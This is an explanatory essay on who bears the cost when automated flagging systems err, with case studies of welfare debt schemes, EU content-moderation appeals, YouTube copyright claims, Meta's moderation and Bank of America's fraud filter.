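MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules that people had written. The court in Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." In the Dutch childcare benefit affair, however, the tax authority began using a learned model in 2013 to score benefit applications for risk, based on patterns in earlier ones. Staff investigated the applications with high scores. Gilman reports that the system associated fraud with low incomes and ethnic minorities, partly through data on dual nationality. She cites an estimate that it was about 3.5 times as likely to pick out people of foreign descent.

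A high score only started an investigation, though. Officials then ruined families by reading the law to mean that a parent who failed to meet one condition was entitled to none of the year's benefit. If a family received €9,000 towards a nursery bill and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share, it had to repay all €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

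Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why officials suspected them or which document was missing. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the mistrust that followed from the assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Anyone who starts from that assumption will treat almost any gap in the paperwork as evidence of guilt.

As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations and demands for repayment, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Gilman reported in 2026 that the government had promised victims up to €30,000 but that payment had been delayed.

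Officials and courts required Dutch parents to prove everything or repay everything, and Michigan and Australia shifted the burden of proof onto citizens without any learned model. A commentary from the Rotterdam School of Management (2025) blames AI for this kind of shift, and the Dutch model's opacity did make suspicion harder to answer. But while a fairer model would have changed which parents were investigated, those parents would have faced the same rule.

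### Tax credits and Social Security

Silence also counts against claimants in programmes that have had no comparable scandal. When the IRS audits an Earned Income Tax Credit claim by post, it disallows the credit if the claimant doesn't reply. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in 2004 that more than 40% of people who got the agency to reconsider such an audit won back at least some of the credit. In 2007 the Advocate found that claimants with a representative were nearly twice as likely to keep the credit as those without one.

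Both results probably overstate the problem. People who ask for a second look tend to have good cases, and so do people who can find someone to represent them. Neither study measured how many of those who never replied were eligible. The IRS could find out by investigating a random sample of them in person.

Social Security, the US pension and disability programme, recovers overpayments by cutting later benefits. In September 2026, CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* described the usual demand, which gave her 30 days to repay before the agency would halve her benefit until it had recovered the money. If her benefit were $2,000 a month, she would receive $1,000 a month for almost three years.

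Someone in that position can appeal, disputing that the debt exists or that the amount is right. Or they can request a waiver, accepting the debt but asking the agency not to collect it because they weren't at fault and repayment would be unfair or would leave them unable to meet ordinary expenses. The agency generally doesn't start collecting while it considers either request, provided it arrives within the 30 days. In *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), the Supreme Court also required the agency to offer a hearing on a waiver request before recovering any money, because fault is hard to judge from a file. A person who asks only for the debt to be reconsidered has no right to a hearing before recovery.

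These protections are real and much better than Michigan's, but they depend on the person knowing about a form and sending it in. Someone who is ill, or who assumes the government must be right, loses half their income by default.

### How much silence proves

People who defend these defaults usually argue that an honest person would have answered. Silence is some evidence of a breach if people who broke the rules are less likely to reply than those who followed them, but it is often weak.

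The hypothetical welfare agency flagged 4,900 eligible claimants, and 980 of them never answered its letter. Suppose that half of the 1,600 ineligible claimants it flagged, or 800 people, also never answered. Ineligible claimants are then two and a half times as likely to stay silent as eligible ones, but 55% of the silent claimants are still eligible. Even if no ineligible claimant answered, they would make up only 62% of the silent group, which is below the earlier example's 73% threshold for acting against a family.

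Silence multiplies the odds of a breach by the share of rule-breakers who stay silent divided by the share of innocent people who do. If *u* is the share of innocent people who stay silent, the odds can rise by a factor of at most 1/*u*, which happens when every rule-breaker stays silent. In the Australian pilots, about 60% of people didn't make contact. If the rate was the same among people who owed nothing, silence could have raised the odds of a real debt by a factor of at most 1.7.

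A second attempt to contact people makes any remaining silence more informative. Suppose the agency phones its 1,780 silent claimants and reaches three-quarters of the eligible ones but only a quarter of the ineligible ones. That leaves 245 eligible and 600 ineligible claimants still silent, so 71% of the remaining group is ineligible. At $10 a call, the agency spends about $24 per eligible claimant reached.

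### Better defaults

The second attempt needs to use a different channel, because whatever stopped the first letter will probably stop another. Mendyk's agency could have phoned her or asked the employer paying the wages it seized. When a letter comes back undelivered, the agency knows the person never read it, so the lack of a reply doesn't count as silence. The Royal Commission recommended offering contact online, by phone and in person, and recording on a person's file anything that might stop them from dealing with an investigation.

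What silence should lead to after that depends on what the agency wants to do.

| Step the agency wants to take | Reasonable default after a second attempt fails | What the agency should have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend future payments | Suspend, and restart quickly if the person gets in touch | A specific reason to doubt that the person is eligible now |
| Reclaim past payments | Decide on the evidence already in the file | How much it overpaid, and for which weeks |
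| Impose a penalty for fraud | No penalty | That the person meant to mislead it |

HMRC's new child benefit process roughly follows the first row, while MiDAS went straight to the last. Each row needs its own evidence because it covers a separate claim, and a missing reply is very weak evidence of what someone earned in a particular week in 2011 or what they intended when they filled in a form.

An agency that must prove a debt has to ask the employer, as Australian staff did before Robodebt. It should also wait until any dispute is over before collecting the money. The Royal Commission recommended that collection stop while a debt is under review, unless the law expressly allows it to continue.

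Old debts need a further limit. The Royal Commission wanted to restore a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover welfare debts, which would treat claimants like other debtors. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped most of Robodebt, which began with debts about five years old. A better limit would be to expect claimants to produce records only for as long as they were told to keep them. If an agency tells claimants to keep payslips for six months, a payslip missing after two years shouldn't count against them.

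### Fraudsters stay silent too

Dishonest people may take advantage of this. If silence never had consequences, a cheat would do best to ignore the letter, and other cheats would find that out.

A cheat who stays silent would still be at a disadvantage under these defaults. The agency can suspend future payments, the part of the money it can most easily protect, and it can go on to prove the debt from employers' and banks' records. The cheat also gives up the chance to offer an innocent explanation. But the agency loses the ability to win without evidence, which matters for breaches that leave no records, such as cash work. Some people who commit them will keep money they shouldn't have. An agency could reduce the loss by drawing a conclusion from silence when it knows the person received a specific question, already has other evidence, and is asking about something recent that only the person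 could explain.

Proving debts also takes staff. The Australian government expected its 866,857 reviews to save about A$1.1 billion gross, or roughly A$1,270 each. If getting the fortnightly figures from an employer cost A$100, the government would still have kept most of that saving in any case where the debt was real. But checking every file would have cost about A$87 million, and employers would have had to answer hundreds of thousands of requests. A department without that budget would have had to pursue fewer cases, starting with the largest. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 files a year the department's staff had already reviewed probably contained most of the money anyway.

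## Appeals against content removal and who pays for them

A platform may notice a post because its software scans uploads, another user reports it, or someone claims to own the copyright. The platform can then take the post down, show it to fewer people, stop it from earning advertising money, or suspend the account. It usually acts before asking the author anything, and the post stays down unless the author appeals. If the appeal succeeds, the platform puts the post back, but a post announcing a concert is of little use if the concert has already happened.

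### Why platforms remove too much

Platforms often face large penalties for content they leave up but not for content they take down. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) gives two examples. German law at the time allowed fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove some kinds of content within 24 hours. EU rules on terrorist content give platforms one hour to remove it, with penalties of up to 4% of global turnover.

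Earlier studies of copyright complaints found problems at every stage. In one sample, 31% of the complaints were of doubtful validity. People who send complaints in bulk lose little when they are wrong, so they have no reason to check carefully. In a 2004 test, a researcher posted an 1871 work by Multatuli, one of the most famous Dutch authors, on a website that stated the work was out of copyright. The researcher then demanded its removal in the name of an invented owner, and seven of ten Dutch internet providers complied. Authors contest few removals, often fewer than 1%, which is well below the share of complaints that appear to be faulty.

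Most of this evidence concerns copyright, and legal liability doesn't explain everything platforms remove. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions. A platform's terms may ban more than the law does to avoid liability, but the platform also wants to please advertisers and users. Commercial motives can also favour keeping content up. Google contests many requests to remove search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", probably because gaps would make its search engine worse.

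### Making the platform pay in a laboratory

Fiala and Husovec tested whether platforms would make fewer mistakes if they had to pay for them. They recruited 148 students at Tilburg University and paired them, with one playing a platform and the other a creator, although the instructions mentioned neither role. The platform player had 15 seconds to say whether a maze had a solution, which half the mazes did. Answering "yes" stood for removing a post. The creator could study the same maze for 30 seconds.

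Each player started a round with 10 tokens. If the platform answered "yes", the creator lost 4 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct, and the platform lost nothing. A wrong "no" added 10 percentage points to the chance that the platform would lose everything it had earned over five rounds. The creator could spend 2 tokens on a complaint, but the computer passed only a quarter of complaints on to the platform, which then had to change its answer or lose a token. Creators had good reason to give up, because a 2-token complaint had at best a one-in-four chance of recovering 4 tokens, an average return of 1 token.

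After these 15 rounds, about half the students played another 15 with an appeals body. A creator whose complaint had failed could pay 5 tokens to appeal to this body, which always ruled correctly. If the creator won, the platform had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens. A creator who complained and then appealed spent 7 tokens in total and got back 12 by winning, so doing both was profitable on average for anyone at least 58% sure of being right.

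The other students continued under the original rules. The table compares the two groups in the last 15 rounds.

| | No appeals body | Appeals body |
|---|---|---|
| Platform wrongly removes at first | 30% of decisions | 19% |
| Platform wrongly leaves up at first | 12% of decisions | 18% |
| Removals that creators complain about | 12% | 44% |
| Final decisions that are correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
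| Creator's earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

The charge made platforms less inclined to remove content, but at first they made almost as many mistakes in total (37% compared with 42%), and the difference could be due to chance. The size of the penalties helps explain why the two kinds of mistake became equally common. A wrong "no" put roughly 5 tokens at risk, about a tenth of five rounds' earnings, while a wrong "yes" cost 8 tokens if the creator appealed, as most did.

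The improvement in final decisions came mainly from the appeals themselves. Creators appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. With the threat of an appeal, 74% of first decisions on easy mazes were correct, compared with 61% without it, but the threat made no difference on hard mazes. A charge can persuade a platform to take more care, but that won't help much with cases it can't judge in the time available.

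Several features of the game made the appeals body look better than a real one would. It never made a mistake, and whether a maze has a solution is a matter of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is hateful. The value of the removed content always exceeded the cost of complaining to the platform, and platforms couldn't retaliate against creators who complained. No player represented the people a harmful post might hurt. The experiment is good evidence that a charge can make appeals worth bringing, but it doesn't establish how large a regulator should make the charge.

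### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users several ways to challenge a platform's decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must normally send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the facts the platform relied on, identify the law or term the user allegedly broke, and explain how to appeal. It must also disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. To be useful in an appeal, the statement should quote the offending sentence.

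Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can use software to help decide complaints, but it can't rely on software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. But a reviewer with a few seconds per post may simply follow the flag, as staff did in the UK child benefit scheme.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The user doesn't have to complain to the platform first, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, and pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses the user's reasonable costs. A user who loses generally doesn't have to pay the platform's costs. Small companies are exempt from both the complaint system and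 the dispute bodies.

These terms are more favorable to users than those in the laboratory. A creator in the game risked 7 tokens, but a European user risks mainly time, so appealing can be worthwhile even with a 20% chance of winning. That helps people without money, but platforms will also have to pay for some hopeless cases.

The law is also weaker than the experiment because dispute bodies can't issue binding decisions. Fiala and Husovec describe the draft of the Act as allowing them to, but the final version doesn't, as the Irish regulator confirms in Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*. Platforms have to engage in good faith, but they can leave a post down even after a ruling against them. A user who wants to force them to restore it has to go to court.

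The fee may also do less to discourage wrong decisions than it seems to. RTÉ (2025) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, would fund itself by charging social media companies for each case and was not charging users. If a company pays the same fee whether it wins or loses, and the user has no costs to reimburse, the company pays nothing extra for a wrong decision once the case has begun. It still has a reason to avoid disputes, but it can do that either by making better decisions or by not telling users that the dispute bodies exist. A much higher charge for the loser would be closer to what the experiment tested.

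### What users have won

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. Very few of the other 115 million complaints went beyond the platform. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

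Use has since grown. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
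| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre never saw the content in the other 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, because the platform didn't send it. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default. Formally, this is the opposite of what happened to welfare claimants in Michigan, because the stronger party now loses by not responding. But the platform can ignore the ruling, and the centre says that frustrated users write to it every week.

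The defaults also make success rates hard to interpret. Users won 88% of decisions when defaults are counted, but only 59% of those in which the centre reviewed the content. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) said the centre had overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 decisions, a figure that also included defaults. None of these rates measures how often platforms are wrong overall, because people choose which decisions to dispute.

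YouTube sent the centre no content in the first reporting period, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube replied that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun sending content, though it maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

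A platform might also doubt whether a dispute body is impartial. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that earns a fee for each case has some reason to please them. Appeals Centre Europe could also have a reason to favour Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that it started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. Its results don't suggest that it favours Meta, at least for removed posts, where it overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions and 47% of Instagram's, compared with 49% of TikTok's.

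Regulators could make it more expensive for a platform to leave an appeal unanswered than to lose on the merits. Under a flat fee, not answering may be the cheapest option, because the platform avoids having to find the post and can then ignore the decision. Regulators could also require platforms to report whether they carried out each decision. The centre still doesn't receive this information consistently.

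### Copyright complaints on YouTube

Copyright disputes fall outside Appeals Centre Europe's remit, and YouTube handles most of them through its own system. Under US law, a copyright owner can send a platform a notice demanding that it remove a video. The uploader can reply with a counter-notice explaining why they have the right to use the material. If the claimant doesn't show within 10 business days that it has gone to court, the video goes back up.

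YouTube also runs Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with reference files that approved rightsholders supply. When it finds a match, the rightsholder can block the video, take its advertising money or track its views. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* describes what happens if someone contests the claim.

| Stage | Who has to act next | Time allowed | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
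| Content ID makes a claim | Uploader | No deadline | The claim stands |
| Uploader disputes it | Claimant | 30 days | The claim ends |
| Claimant insists and uploader appeals | Claimant | 7 days | The claim ends |
| Claimant has the video removed and uploader sends a counter-notice | Claimant | 10 business days to show it has gone to court | The video returns |

If an uploader disputes a Content ID claim and the claimant doesn't reply, the uploader wins. This is a good default because the claimant is usually a company with staff to answer. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders won 67% of their disputes that year, usually because the claimant gave up or didn't reply. Only 10,698 claims reached a counter-notice, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

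But uploaders have to object first, and they disputed only 12.8 million of the 2.5 billion Content ID claims, or 0.51%. By contrast, they sent counter-notices for 9.9% of the removals that people requested through YouTube's public web form. Uploaders probably have less to gain from disputing a Content ID claim, since rightsholders let the video stay up and took the advertising money in more than 90% of cases. Many of the claims are no doubt correct too, though the low dispute rate doesn't prove it.

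In the second half of 2023, 94% of YouTube uploaders whose dispute failed didn't appeal. Among those who did appeal, including some who had skipped the dispute stage, 54% won, and 75% won in 2025. The people who gave up may have had weaker cases. They also had reason to be nervous, because the claimant decides the dispute, usually risks losing only the claim, and can respond to an appeal by asking YouTube to remove the video, which can put a copyright strike on the uploader's channel.

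YouTube also filters counter-notices. Of those it received for removals in late 2023, it forwarded 21% to the claimant and rejected 76%, often because they lacked legally required details or didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. Crediting the copyright owner, for example, isn't a defence. But YouTube could also reject a counter-notice from someone who has a valid right but no lawyer, and the claimant would never have to answer it.

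Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a case from autumn 2026 in which Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos, claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. The company sells a tool that files copyright complaints automatically. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected both of her appeals. When a reporter from the news site 404 Media emailed Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes, saying the video hadn't received any views, although it had 125,000.

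Earlier in the year, a user of the music distributor Vydia made Content ID claims against videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. Vydia released the claims and banned the user after the matter became public, according to Music Business Worldwide (2026). Publicity has become a regular way to appeal. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos in which creators complained publicly about copyright enforcement. Publicity works best for people who already have an audience or can interest a journalist.

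YouTube puts more of the burden on claimants when it checks Content ID's reference files. If a file looks suspicious, YouTube asks the rightsholder to review it. If the rightsholder doesn't reply, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. One bad file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's.

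Only 7,626 rightsholders had access to YouTube's Content ID in 2025, while anyone can use the public form. YouTube judged more than 6% of removal requests made through the form to be probable false claims of ownership, a rate over ten times higher than for its other removal tools. It can close the accounts of people who abuse these tools, but that doesn't compensate the uploaders. Claimants who file in bulk could pay a deposit and lose part of it to the uploader after each false claim. Occasional claimants could be exempt, so that a singer could report a stolen song without paying a deposit.

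### Meta's mistakes and banned accounts

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* reports that the company removed millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate leaves out large spam attacks, and nobody outside the company can check it.

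Meta decided to keep searching for illegal and severely harmful content but to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. By the third quarter, it reported that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90%, according to Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. But it also reported that just over 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one in ten was still wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports at least 36.5 million wrong flags on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

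If mistakes fell by 90% while the share of removals that were wrong fell by half at most, most of the reduction must have come from removing less. The two estimates may not use the same method, but other figures also suggest this. Meta removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Some of the difference reflects looser rules. Relying on user reports also shifts work from people who post lawful content to people targeted by unlawful content.

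Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because a ban can cut someone off from their friends, years of photographs and sometimes their income. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about bans in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by March 2026, making them its most common type of case, but it saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned about a third of those bans. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech over content that didn't degrade anyone in a protected group, and TikTok carried out the Centre's decision to overturn the ban.

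We can't tell from the one-third figure how many of the other bans were wrong, because the platforms effectively chose which cases the centre could examine. In some cases they said they couldn't find the content, and in others they sent only the user's profile description. If a platform can't produce the post for which it banned someone, it hasn't met even a low burden of proof and should restore the account. But platforms said that most of these users had broken rules about accounts, and a ban for running a fake account may not rest on any particular post. For such a ban, the platform would need to produce other evidence, such as login records.

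The centre doesn't take cases about child sexual abuse material, so it can't hear appeals against some of the gravest accusations. It also excludes cases about hacked accounts and impersonation. A parent falsely accused of child abuse over a holiday photo would have to go to another certified body or a court.

### Extra review for powerful users

Meta once gave extra protection against wrong flags to some of the users who needed it least. Its cross-check programme added a layer of review before the company acted against posts from the accounts of millions of celebrities, politicians and other influential people. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions and advises the company, began examining the programme in 2021 after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed details.

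According to the Oversight Board, as quoted by TipRanks, Meta said it was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million errors a day. Meta couldn't check every decision twice, but BusinessLIVE's *Meta Oversight Board demands overhaul of VIP exemption* (2022) reports the Board's finding that cross-check gave priority to users who were commercially valuable to the company. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that had already called the favouritism "not publicly defensible."

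Giving celebrities' removals extra review is a poor use of reviewers. Suppose that 5% of removals are wrong among both celebrities and ordinary users, and that Meta has time to check 1,000. It will find 50 mistakes whichever group it checks. If celebrities would have had 90% of theirs reversed anyway, because they have contacts at the company or can complain to the press, the extra review prevents only 5 lasting errors. Reviewing ordinary users' removals instead would prevent 45, if only 10% of their mistakes would otherwise have been reversed.

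There is still a case for protecting some prominent accounts, because removing an opposition leader's post the week before an election harms voters as well as the politician. But that argument depends on what the public would lose, not on how much business an account brings in, so it would also cover a little-known local reporter. The benefit of protection also has to be weighed against the harm done when a rule-breaking post stays up for an extra day in front of millions of followers.

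### People harmed by what stays up

People harmed by posts that a platform wrongly leaves up often can't contest the decision easily either. Someone insulted in a post may never see it, and someone who loses money to a fake investment advert learns only afterwards that it broke the rules. The Digital Services Act addresses this by letting people who report a post use the same complaint system and dispute bodies as people whose posts are removed. Platforms pay the fee when they lose either kind of dispute, so in principle it doesn't reward them for leaving everything up.

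The need for appeals against refusals to remove posts appears to be large. When Appeals Centre Europe could review such posts, it disagreed with the platform 70% of the time for alleged hate speech and in 36 of 45 cases of alleged fraud. Many of the hate speech cases came from organisations that know the rules and collect examples, so the rate of disagreement for all reported posts is probably lower. These organisations also provide the help that individuals lack. For example, the Slovak association digiQ brought cases about attacks on Roma people, migrants and others, and won 84% of those the centre reviewed.

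Winning changed little, however. The centre made more than 1,000 decisions in cases from digiQ and two other organisations, but it knows of only a handful of rulings against platforms that the platforms have carried out. In March 2026 another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse of footballers after a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre ruled against Instagram in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts remained up.

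Charging platforms for wrongful removals could lead them to leave up more content they should remove, unless something balanced the charge. In the laboratory, platforms left up more mazes they should have removed once they had to pay for wrongful removals. Meta's retreat has drawn a similar objection, which shows that both kinds of error can harm the same group of people. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the company's admission that automated flags cause mistakes, some of which had suppressed LGBTQ+ content. But in January 2025 it condemned the accompanying rule changes for allowing more abuse of LGBTQ+ people.

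Better detection would reduce both missed hate speech and wrongful removals. Much of the hate speech that digiQ reported was in Slovak and had escaped the platforms' filters or never been assessed. Lowering the threshold for every language would remove more lawful posts in other languages without necessarily catching these. Slovak-speaking reviewers would help catch them and also help reduce wrongful removals.

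The right default also depends on the content. A fake bank advert can empty someone's savings within an hour, so it makes sense to remove it on fairly weak suspicion and let the advertiser, who can identify a business and show documents, appeal. Delaying a political post harms its author more, and a platform can often leave it up until a person reviews it, unless it threatens someone. For many posts in between, a warning screen or an age limit would protect viewers without silencing the author. In December 2025, a Czech photographer appealed after Facebook removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. Meta restored the photo in March 2026, after the centre had recommended limiting it to adults. Meta could have applied that limit at the start and left the photo up while someone checked it.

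## Making banks bear the cost of wrong holds

A bank that wrongly holds someone's money can release it later, but by then the customer may owe late fees or have missed the rent. Banks can prevent this more easily than most organizations that use flagging systems, because they can advance the customer the disputed amount while they investigate. For decades, US law has required them to do so in some disputes.

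Holds on money and credit differ in who goes without while the check runs.

| Kind of hold | Who is out of pocket during the check |
|---|---|
| Delayed deposit | The depositor, who can't yet spend the cheque |
| Declined card | The shop, which may lose a sale, and the customer if they have no other way to pay |
| Frozen account | The customer, who can't reach any of the money and may not receive new wages or benefits |
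| Delayed outgoing payment | The person waiting for the money, and the payer if the delay leads to late fees |
| Disputed credit-report entry | The borrower, who may lose a loan or pay more for one |

The bank itself loses little in any of these cases unless the law makes it pay.

### The US rule for disputed payments

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit card payments, cash machine withdrawals and most other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. They apply when money has already left the account and the customer says it shouldn't have.

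Suppose a thief uses a cash machine to take $800 from a customer's account. The customer can report the theft by phone or in writing, up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The report has to identify the account and explain why the customer thinks there is an error, but the customer doesn't have to prove the theft.

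The bank then has 10 business days to investigate and reply. It can take up to 45 calendar days, but only if it credits the $800 to the account within those 10 business days. That limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, payments made abroad and payments from very new accounts. These deadlines appear in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America. The customer must have full use of the provisional credit during the investigation, according to America's Credit Unions' *Provisional Credit under Regulation E*.

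If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it can take the credit back, but it must explain why in writing and provide the documents it relied on if the customer asks. It must also keep honouring the customer's cheques and regular payments for five business days, so that the reversal doesn't leave bills unpaid.

A bank can't reject a customer's report of an unauthorised payment without investigating in good faith and having a reasonable basis for its conclusion. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment. The court can award three times the customer's losses if the bank knowingly rejected a valid claim. Customers bear up to $50 of the loss if they report a stolen card within two business days, and up to $500 if they report it later.

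Provisional credit is an interim payment like those in welfare disputes, except that a private company funds it. Advancing $800 for the remaining month or so of an investigation would cost a bank about $3 at 5% annual interest. The greater risk is that a dishonest customer spends the money and disappears. If that happened in one case in twenty, the bank would lose an average of $40 per claim. A bank can spread this cost over all its customers, while an honest customer who lost $800 might have to borrow at a much higher rate.

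Under the rule, a customer can still go without the money for two weeks. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Billing Error Procedures*, if the bank asks for written confirmation of a phone report and doesn't get it within 10 business days, it no longer owes the provisional credit, although it must still investigate. Some banks also make reporting harder than the law allows. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* describes banks that tell customers to visit a branch, get an affidavit notarised, file a police report or contact the merchant first. The rule also generally doesn't help people whom a fraudster persuades to send the money themselves, because they authorised the payment.

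### Deposits and credit reports

Regulation CC, which covers deposits, leaves customers with more of the cost. A US bank must normally let customers spend the first $275 of a day's cheque deposits on the next business day and most of the rest one business day later. The bank can wait longer if the deposits exceed $6,725, the account is often overdrawn, or the bank has reasonable cause to doubt that the cheque will clear. These holds usually end within seven business days of the deposit.

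The bank has to give the reason for the hold and the date the money will be available. It can't base its doubts on the type of cheque or the class of person depositing it. But if the cheque turns out to be good, the bank generally owes the depositor nothing for the delay. The main exception is that it must refund overdraft fees caused by some holds if it gave no notice at the time of the deposit.

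Cheque scams are a good reason to treat deposits differently. In a common one, a fraudster sends someone a fake cheque and asks them to forward part of the money. If the bank releases the money before discovering the fake, it can take the full amount back from the depositor, who has already sent some of it away. Releasing only a small amount early limits that loss and gives honest customers something to live on. If the bank could confirm the cheque with the issuing bank in an hour, it would have little reason to hold the money for a week.

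The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people a more favourable default when they dispute an entry on their credit report. The credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must check with the lender or other company that supplied the information. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau must delete or correct it, so the borrower benefits when the lender doesn't reply.

But the disputed entry can stay on the credit report during the investigation, and the borrower gets nothing like provisional credit. If an error raised the interest rate on a five-year, $20,000 car loan from 6% to 7%, the borrower would pay about $560 more over the life of the loan. Correcting the report a month after the borrower signed wouldn't change the rate. The lender that reported the entry may also check it against the same faulty record that produced it.

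If a borrower wins a dispute over a credit entry, the lender could lower the loan's rate retrospectively, and whoever supplied the wrong entry could pay the difference. This would be a better compromise than removing every disputed entry immediately, which would let people with bad debts hide them by filing a dispute just before applying for a loan.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California. Thieves stole money from many of the cards, and reports of theft surged in the summer of 2020. The bank had been checking such reports by comparing the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home or usual spending, looking at footage from its own cash machines, or contacting the customer.

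On 28 September 2020 the bank replaced these checks with an automated filter that flagged any report meeting at least one of three indicators. The CFPB found that the bank automatically rejected the flagged reports and, for most of the next six months, also froze the customers' accounts, which stopped them from receiving new benefits. People who had reported a theft lost access to their remaining money, while those who hadn't noticed a theft could keep using their cards.

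The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of individual accounts, but called this "unmanageable" at the volume it faced. The filter rejected about 188,000 reports from customers whom the CFPB counted as wrongly denied. The order doesn't give the total number of reports the filter rejected, so the share of its flags that were wrong is unknown.

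The bank also ran the filter on older California cases and reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had already told customers were permanent. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

Getting an account unfrozen was very hard. The bank's first letters rejected the report without mentioning the freeze. Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, which was answering and resolving only 1% of calls in August 2020. The bank hadn't told the agency about the filter in advance. It made exceptions only for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

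Asking another organisation before asking the customer is often sensible, but here the bank referred customers to an agency that couldn't answer, leaving those customers without money in the meantime. Some waited months and faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. In March 2021 the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and let customers unblock them by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It kept using the filter alone to reject reports until June.

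In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $125 million, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. The fines total about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 reports, but they went to the government. Customers were to receive separate redress, which the CFPB estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*.

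The redress was better designed than most of the welfare settlements. The bank had to identify the affected customers itself, repay the stolen amounts and add a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze. People with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB also barred the bank from rejecting a report or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

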